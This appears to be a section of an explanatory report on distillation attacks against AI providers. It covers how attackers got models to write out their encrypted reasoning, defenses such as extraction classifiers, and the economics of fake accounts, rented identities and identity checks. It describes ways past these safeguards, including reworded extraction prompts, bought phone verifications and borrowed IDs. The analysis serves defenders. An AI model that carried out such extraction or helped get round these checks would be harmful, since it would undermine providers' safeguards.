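Along with a readable summary, providers commonly return the model's full reasoning in encrypted form so that the model can use it later in the conversation. Because the model can read the encrypted text, the attackers in OpenAI's July case asked it to write the text out.

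Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. 许 describes three layers:

- Limits on access to the reasoning. On Anthropic's newest large models, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation, which attackers had done to try the same extraction repeatedly. Older models cannot read newer models' reasoning, and only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
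- A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language.
- Penalties for repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1 percent.

Sonnet 5.5's restriction works much like B4B's transformations, since encrypted reasoning collected through one account is useless to another. The date rule makes new accounts less useful to an attacker than old ones. The classifier evaluates each request regardless of who sends it, so spreading requests over more accounts does not help any one of them get through. Only the lower usage limits depend on recognizing a persistent attacker, who can escape them by switching accounts.

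The 90 to 99 percent reduction in reasoning tokens extracted is an early estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so the estimate might omit methods that its classifier misses. Some distillers may also have moved to other companies' models, which Anthropic warns will happen if those companies do not adopt similar defenses. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic.

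OpenAI reported in November that, in its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. Both figures are averages, according to 日本時事新聞. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes two of the measures behind the drop. If anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check the instructions that the model sends to outside software, because attackers could otherwise have the model write its reasoning there.

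If attempts succeed independently, an attacker needs about two attempts to extract one piece of reasoning at a 54 percent success rate, and about 500 at 0.2 percent. With a charge of one cent for each attempt, blocked or not, a million pieces would cost about $18,500 without the filter and $5 million with it. If the provider also closed an account after ten blocked attempts, each piece would use up 50 accounts. A filter of this kind makes the identity cost matter much more, because nearly every query the attacker sends is now flagged.

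However, the chances may not be independent. If one phrasing in 500 works every time, an attacker has to find it only once and can then send it from any number of accounts until the provider notices and blocks it. The July campaign looked like this, with thousands of users sending requests that followed the same pattern. An average success rate does not distinguish this case from one where the chances are independent, although the two require vastly different amounts of effort from the attacker.

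These defenses also harm honest customers. On a service with 10 million requests a day, an error rate just below 0.1 percent would block nearly 10,000 legitimate requests, and the senders would have to pay for them. The ban on editing conversations has forced some developers to update their software. O'Shei objects to any hiding of reasoning. He argues that customers pay for these tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run for longer.

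### What an attacker can rebuild from summaries

Hiding the reasoning protects a model only if the visible part of the answer is a poor substitute for it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the visible part can be a good substitute. Researchers usually test a defense by distilling a copy and measuring it immediately. A serious competitor would then train the copy by reinforcement learning, in which the copy attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

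The researchers first compared training methods on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost all the models they tried, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation widened the range of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. A copier can therefore use imperfect answers from the original model, as long as they help the copy solve harder problems at least occasionally.

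They then tested antidistillation sampling, which distorts the text a model writes to spoil any copy trained on it. At three strengths, it lowered the original model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The copies were worse right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as a copy trained on undistorted text, and better than a model that had never seen the original's answers. Only the strongest distortion did lasting damage to the copies, and it left the original model too poor to sell. Even a loss of 10 percent is probably too much for a commercial service.

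The third experiment dealt with hidden reasoning. The researchers took an open model, whose full reasoning they could read, and had another model summarize that reasoning. They gave the summaries and final answers to a small, weak model, which wrote out plausible full reasoning. The rebuilt reasoning did not have to match the original, as long as it was useful for training. A copy with 3 billion parameters trained on the rebuilt reasoning did worse at first than one trained on the original. After reinforcement learning, the two copies performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems.

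Javaheri and colleagues repeated this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the companies' own APIs return. For comparison, they extracted the full reasoning of the Claude and GPT models with a method they disclosed to the companies. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on rebuilt reasoning again performed about as well as copies trained on the full text. They could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the extraction method.

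By contrast, O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning. Both results may be right. The Oxford-led experiments used an expander, small models and problems that were much more mathematical, and a light round of reinforcement learning may not be enough to close the gap. Summaries may also lose more in long programming tasks than in short mathematical ones. Anthropic's 8.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with either result, because it is unclear whether the copies received any further training.

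The researchers concede that a real campaign would involve models far larger than theirs, and that mathematics is only one of the abilities worth copying. Their experiments show that hiding the reasoning can fail, but not that it fails for the models most worth protecting. Access to the full reasoning would still save a copier with little computing power a good deal of reinforcement learning.

Their broader argument does not depend on the size of the models. A provider can leave out more of the answer, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a competitor who wants to train on it. Customers will prefer a more helpful rival to a model that omits steps. Refusals make sense mainly for narrow, high-risk topics, such as the cybersecurity questions that Claude Fable 5 declines. Hiding the reasoning also gives no protection against someone who uses the model to grade a copy's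 answers, since the grades are useful without it.

Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend more work on batch-level defenses, which judge a set of related queries together. They note that, judging by published reports, such defenses have so far detected campaigns only after the fact. To work in real time, a defense would have to solve the same linking problem as queries arrive, recognizing related ones from many accounts in different places.

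## What an identity costs, and what it would have to cost

A provider that cannot tell which accounts belong together can still try to make every account expensive. Most of the calculations so far assume an identity cost, *c*, of $1. Researchers have measured what accounts and their ingredients sell for, and the real cost is often lower.

### Market prices for fake accounts

Some sellers register accounts in bulk for spammers, scammers and others who want many accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 of these sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents. Sellers filled 70 percent of the orders within a day.

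Accounts that had passed more checks cost more. A Twitter account with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, and one without cost 3 cents. Sellers asked about 10 cents for a Facebook account that had not gone through a phone check, and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one that had. (The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so some of the Facebook offers may have been scams.)

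Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied the market for Google accounts with a verified phone number in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014). The accounts cost between 8.5 and 50 cents each. Google disabled 68 percent of the first batch within a month.

The best recent figures come from the University of Cambridge. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues tracked the price of only one part of what an account requires, the verification code that most platforms text to a new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these texts for customers. The researchers found 17 such vendors, ranked them by web traffic and built a price index from a few of the largest. Every day a script collects each vendor's price and stock for more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI, in 197 countries. The averages are weighted by stock,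 so offers with few verifications available count for little, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*.

The table shows some averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
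| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. An attacker can avoid those prices by buying numbers from a cheaper country, unless the platform blocks them.

Buying a verification code does not always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of the attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. If both vendors charged the American average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and about 29 cents from the second. The cost of an identity is therefore the market price divided by the share of purchases that work, plus the cost of whatever else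 the account needs.

### What happened when platforms tightened their checks

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues used their purchases to learn how the sellers' software chose names and filled in forms, then searched a year of Twitter registrations for the same patterns. They found several million fraudulent accounts, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of those the 27 sellers had registered. Prices barely changed afterward, and sellers delivered as quickly as before. But when the researchers bought accounts immediately after the purge, Twitter had suspended 90 percent of them before delivery.

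A buyer who bore that loss would have paid 40 cents per working account instead of 4. Some sellers promised to replace accounts that died within 48 hours, which would have shifted the loss to them, at least until they raised their prices. Anyone looking only at the list price would have concluded that the purge had failed.

At Google, by contrast, the price of phone-verified accounts first fell by 30 to 40 percent, because sellers had found a source of free internet phone numbers. Between October and January, accounts created with these numbers made up 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. In January, Google blocked the free numbers and allowed only one account per number from some other services and carriers. Prices returned to their earlier level but rose no further. When Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought a new batch of accounts in April, only 12 percent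 used the phone company that had supplied 80 percent before. They recommend watching prices as an early warning, since a sudden fall probably means that a defense has stopped working.

Laws can also reduce supply. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, although vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

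Demand seems to affect prices less. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook. An attacker who needs a few thousand accounts could therefore probably buy them without raising the price much.

### The break-even condition

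Suppose each answer is worth *v* to the attacker, each query costs *p*, and an account survives for *B* queries before the provider closes it or its cap stops it. The account then earns the attacker *B*(*v* − *p*), so buying it is unprofitable when

*c* > *B*(*v* − *p*)

Equivalently, *v* is less than *p* + *c*/*B*, where *c*/*B* is the surcharge that a cap adds to each query.

In the June campaign that Anthropic attributed to people linked to Alibaba, 25,000 accounts averaged about 1,150 queries each. At that rate, a $1 account adds 0.09 cents to the price of a query. To add 10 cents, the provider would have to make an account cost $115, or cap a $1 account at 10 queries.

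Whether 10 cents is enough depends on *v*, which no one has published. Anthropic says only that distillation gives a competitor powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost and time of developing them. The table therefore assumes three values for the whole collection of 28.8 million answers, with queries at one cent each, and shows how much an identity would have to cost to make the campaign unprofitable:

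| Value of all the answers | Value per answer | Identity cost needed at 1,150 queries per account | At 100 queries | At 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.5 cents | $28 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| $10 million | 35 cents | $390 | $34 | $3.40 |
| $100 million | $3.47 | $4,000 | $350 | $35 |

The condition treats every answer as equally valuable, but the last million answers are probably worth less to a laboratory than the first million. If so, raising the cost of an identity would shrink a campaign before stopping it. That could still help the provider, depending on how much worse the copy is with fewer answers.

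The figure of 1,150 also comes from a time when accounts were cheap. If they cost $115, an attacker would try to get more queries out of each one. A $115 account that lasted for the 50,000 one-cent queries that Anthropic's lowest tier allows in a month would add only 0.23 cents per query, so the provider would need detectors that closed the account much earlier.

### Who pays when identities are expensive

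The provider can change two quantities in the condition, and each affects different honest customers. Lowering *B* hurts heavy users. A programmer's AI agent can use up 100 queries in an hour, so no one could sell a coding assistant with the caps in the last two columns.

Raising *c* hurts light users because they spread the cost over fewer queries. With a one-time cost of $115, someone who asks 100 questions in a year and then leaves pays $1.15 per question, while a company that sends 50,000 queries pays 0.23 cents for each.

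If the provider wants one rule for everyone, it has to set *B* at the level its heaviest honest customers need. If those customers need 50,000 queries, adding 10 cents to the attacker's price per query requires an identity cost of $5,000. The provider can lower that cost only if it closes attackers' accounts well before they reach the cap, or if it trusts some customers with more queries than others.

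### Phone numbers and payment cards

Phone and card checks take honest customers a minute, because most already have a phone and a card. But neither check limits a person to one account. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examines public websites that display the text messages sent to shared phone numbers, so anyone can register with one of those numbers. A private SIM card also works on hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from the most popular ones and sell verifications for the rest cheaply. A phone check on a prediction API therefore adds only a small part of the price of a SIM card to the cost of an identity.

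The provider can refuse numbers from phone companies with a bad record, but this soon blocks honest people too. Among Google accounts that used numbers from the most abused company, an internet phone service, 41 percent were legitimate. For the next seven companies on the list, most of them ordinary mobile carriers in countries such as India and Indonesia, between 91 and 99 percent were legitimate, so blocking any one of them would have shut out at least ten legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one.

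Requiring a payment card has a similar weakness, since one customer can hold several cards. It also prevents people without a card from opening an account.

### Deposits

A provider could instead ask for a deposit and return it when the customer leaves in good standing. An honest customer would lose only the interest, which at 5 percent is $5.75 a year on a $115 deposit.

The attacker loses the deposit only on accounts that the provider catches. If the provider catches half of them, a deposit of *D* adds *D*/2 to the identity cost, so adding $115 requires a $230 deposit. An attacker whose queries look like everyone else's would get most of its deposits back. Even so, 25,000 accounts at $230 each would tie up $5.75 million for the length of the campaign.

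Wrongful bans do more harm too, because the customer loses the deposit as well as the account. The provider would also profit from each ban unless it gave the money away. Many students and developers in poorer countries could not afford a $230 deposit to try a service.

### Budgets that grow with age

Providers often give new customers small budgets and raise them over time. Economists have studied why newcomers get worse treatment where names are free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random and can cooperate or cheat each time. Players take part for a limited time, can change their names whenever they like, and occasionally make mistakes.

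If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheater can take a new name after each meeting and lose nothing. Players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they build a good record, so that a cheater who changes names must go through the bad treatment again. If cheating once gains $20, the bad treatment has to cost the newcomer at least $20. Honest newcomers bear this cost too, because no one can distinguish them from a returning cheater. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They proved that in their game no equilibrium (a pattern of behavior in which no player gains by being the only one to change) sustains significantly more cooperation than this one.

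Entry fees would let players trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee excludes people who would gain little from joining. A deposit has the same drawback.

A ban works the same way for a provider that sells answers, although the provider is not a player in this game. A banned attacker loses only the advantages an established account has over a new one, plus the price of the new account. If new accounts start with full query budgets, the attacker loses only that price.

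Suppose an account may send 10 queries on its first day and 10 more each day after that than the day before. It can send 150 queries in its first five days, compared with 500 under a flat limit of 100 a day. Its total reaches 1,200 after 15 days and 10,350 after 45 days, the length of the June campaign. A growing budget helps a provider that catches attackers within days, but is worse than the flat limit if attackers survive for a month.

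Attackers can also create accounts before they need them. Twitter accounts sold in 2012 and 2013 were typically 31 days old at sale, and one seller's were typically 323 days old. Sellers advertised "pre-aged" accounts as a better product. Twitter eventually suspended only 8 percent of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. Waiting for accounts to age delays an attacker's first campaign, but adds almost nothing to the cost of later ones if the attacker always has new accounts aging.

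A provider can require a record of paid use rather than account age alone. The attacker then has to pay for queries while the account builds its record, but those queries can be part of the attack unless the provider can tell them from ordinary ones. Such rules also make old accounts more valuable to thieves.

### Identity documents and business records

A government that issues one passport per person is close to the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. In 2026, the largest AI providers rely on such documents for some customers.

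OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may ask for verification before it opens certain models, features or programs. Individuals need an original, physical ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Businesses have to give their legal name, address and contact details, and may need a tax or registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may check against public records. OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

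OpenAI has also become stricter about reuse. When it introduced these checks in April 2025, one document could verify one organization every 90 days, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported, so a single passport could verify about four organizations a year. Now one person may verify only one account or organization, and further attempts may lead to a block.

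Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for a few uses. Customers show a physical ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Persona, a separate company, carries out the checks. Since November 12, Anthropic has also tied eligibility to location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

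If a provider required a document from every customer and accepted each document once, the June campaign would have needed 25,000 people. Neither company does this. OpenAI lets customers who fail or decline the check keep their existing access, so the check limits how many accounts can use the verified features but not how many accounts exist.

Forgery is one way around the check. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that Chinese internet users discuss services that generate fake documents with AI, though many complain about the quality. He also cites Persona, which in the first half of 2026 analyzed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent for clients in many industries. About 86 percent of the cases involved someone presenting a fake image or another imitation to the camera, and 76.5 percent of the attempts did not use AI-generated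 images. These figures cover only the attempts that Persona caught, so they don't show how many succeeded.

### Personhood credentials

A document check gives the provider, or a company working for it, a customer's name and face, but enforcing a query limit only requires knowing whether the person already has an account. Ford and Strauss argued that online misbehavior goes unpunished because virtual identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties," gatherings at which each attendee would receive one anonymous identity. Holding the gatherings at the same time would prevent anyone from attending two, and would satisfy Douceur's condition that everyone be tested together.

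*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that no one can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together.

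One way to build such a credential works as follows:

1. The issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. To open an account, the phone combines the secret number with the service's name to calculate a pseudonym.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a signed secret produced the pseudonym but doesn't reveal the secret.
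5. The service refuses the pseudonym if it already has an account or a ban.

The same person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so a ban is permanent. This would reduce the number of accounts per person, *k*, to 1, provided the service accepts credentials from only one issuer. If it accepts five issuers that do not compare their lists, one person may be able to open five accounts. Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar scheme in 2001, with pseudonyms that are free but that no one can replace.

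Each use of a credential burdens honest users very little, but someone has to build the system and check everyone in person or by document. People whom no issuer recognizes would have no credential. Because the privacy protection gives each person different pseudonyms at OpenAI and Anthropic, a ban at one company would not help the other recognize the attacker.

### The price of borrowing a real person

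Even a perfect check verifies only that a real person took part, so an attacker can pay people to pass it and hand over their accounts. An identity therefore costs the attacker at most what someone will accept to lend theirs, plus the cost of finding that person. If a stolen account is cheaper, the attacker will use that instead.

Antipov cites some evidence about this price from the Hong Kong news site HK01, which found Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar), depending on the subscription plan. The sellers did not guarantee that the accounts wouldn't be banned later. The listings followed a viral post by someone who claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometers from Bali to Sumatra to pay villagers to take part in identity checks. No one has independently confirmed that story. Life.ru's *В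 России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports a similar trade in Russia using the documents of citizens of other former Soviet states, but its only source is a Telegram channel.

If the Indonesian listings are typical, identity checks have raised the price of an account to at least a hundred times that of a 26-cent phone verification. But part of that price is for the subscription. If the cheapest account came with a $20 monthly plan, about $30 would be left for the lender's payment, the seller's work and the profit.

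With a subscription, *p* is zero, so at 1,150 queries per account the listed prices are 4 to 30 cents per query. Under the values assumed above, a collection of answers worth $1 million would no longer be profitable, but one worth $10 million would be, even at the highest price. At 10,000 queries per account, the cheapest listing would cost half a cent per query, and the $1 million collection would be profitable again.

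Buying 25,000 accounts would cost between $1.25 million and $8.5 million. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Even $8.5 million is less than 0.02% of that. A surcharge of 10 cents on each of the 28.8 million exchanges would add only $2.9 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies cut the time and money they need to train a leading model by distilling American ones. They give no figures, but a saving of $11.4 million would cover both the surcharge and the accounts at the higher price.

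For a laboratory with that much money, finding people to lend their identities may be harder than paying them. Recruiting 25,000 people in 45 days means signing up about 560 a day, and each can pass OpenAI's check only once. The laboratory could start recruiting months earlier or use fewer accounts more heavily. But a small group of fraudsters with a few hundred dollars might give up at $50 an account.

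Resellers lower the ceiling further. The Information reports in *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that six of about 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other American models. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman write in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these businesses advertise openly and use accounts registered abroad. If a laboratory sends a tenth of the queries on a reseller's $50 account and other customers pay for the rest, its share of the identity cost is $5.

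A provider can try to make lending more expensive by asking for a new selfie after every *n* queries. If the lender charged *r* for each selfie, this would add *r*/*n* to the price of a query. At $10 per selfie and a check every 100 queries, that is 10 cents, the same as the price per query of a $115 account used for 1,150 queries. The lender would also have to stay available for as long as the account was in use. But a programmer whose software sends 1,000 queries an hour would have to take a selfie every six minutes, and a company whose program runs overnight could not comply.

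The rental price also depends on what the lender could lose. People charge little to lend something they do not use, and a villager who has no interest in Claude loses nothing if Anthropic bans them for life. A credential that people needed for their bank, their doctor and their email would be riskier to lend. Personhood credentials remove much of this risk, because a person's pseudonyms cannot be linked and a ban under one has no effect on the others. This unlinkability protects users' privacy, but it also keeps the rental price low.

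### Privacy and exclusion

Requiring identity documents creates collections of them that thieves can steal. Geudens (2026) makes this argument about identity checks in general in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*. (KYC, "know your customer", and AML, "anti-money laundering", are the rules that make banks identify their clients.) Geudens's example is a theft that came to light on November 25, in which an attacker got into one server at a company that served recycling centers in Belgium and took the personal data of about 1.2 million people. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has also warned that identity data is concentrated with a few vendors. When OpenAI introduced its checks, a developer complained in a forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*,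 that biometric data could end up for sale if a partner company went bankrupt or was hacked.

Anthropic replies that Persona holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic looks at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and that neither company may use them for anything except verification, fraud prevention and legal duties. It also says it does not train models on them. These promises address misuse by the two companies but do less to prevent theft, since a vendor that checks identities for many clients is a more attractive target than any one of them. With personhood credentials, the AI company's vendor would no longer hold the documents, though the credential's issuer would still have to check them.

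Strict identity checks may also push people toward worse risks. Antipov reports warnings from forum users that sellers of fake documents may collect their customers' photographs.

The other objection is that checks shut out legitimate users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Some holders of Chinese passports told EconoTimes they had lost access, while others said they had not. Anthropic's published rules concern where customers live and who owns their companies, so a Russian living in New Zealand should be eligible. Without an explanation from Anthropic, it is hard to know whether the users lost their accounts by mistake, for breaking some other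 rule or under a stricter policy than the published one.

Rules that require original documents also exclude people who have none, and OpenAI's limit of one organization per person is a problem for someone who legitimately runs three. The exclusion is milder because OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some customers for documents, OpenAI lets customers who fail verification keep their existing access, and Anthropic offers an appeal. But attackers get the same unverified access.

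A provider could reduce exclusion by letting each customer choose between a document, a deposit and a long waiting period. Honest customers would pick whichever was easiest for them, and so would the attacker. If the document costs an attacker $50, the deposit $115 and the waiting period almost nothing, an identity costs them almost nothing. Each option therefore has to cost an attacker as much as the others or come with a smaller query budget.
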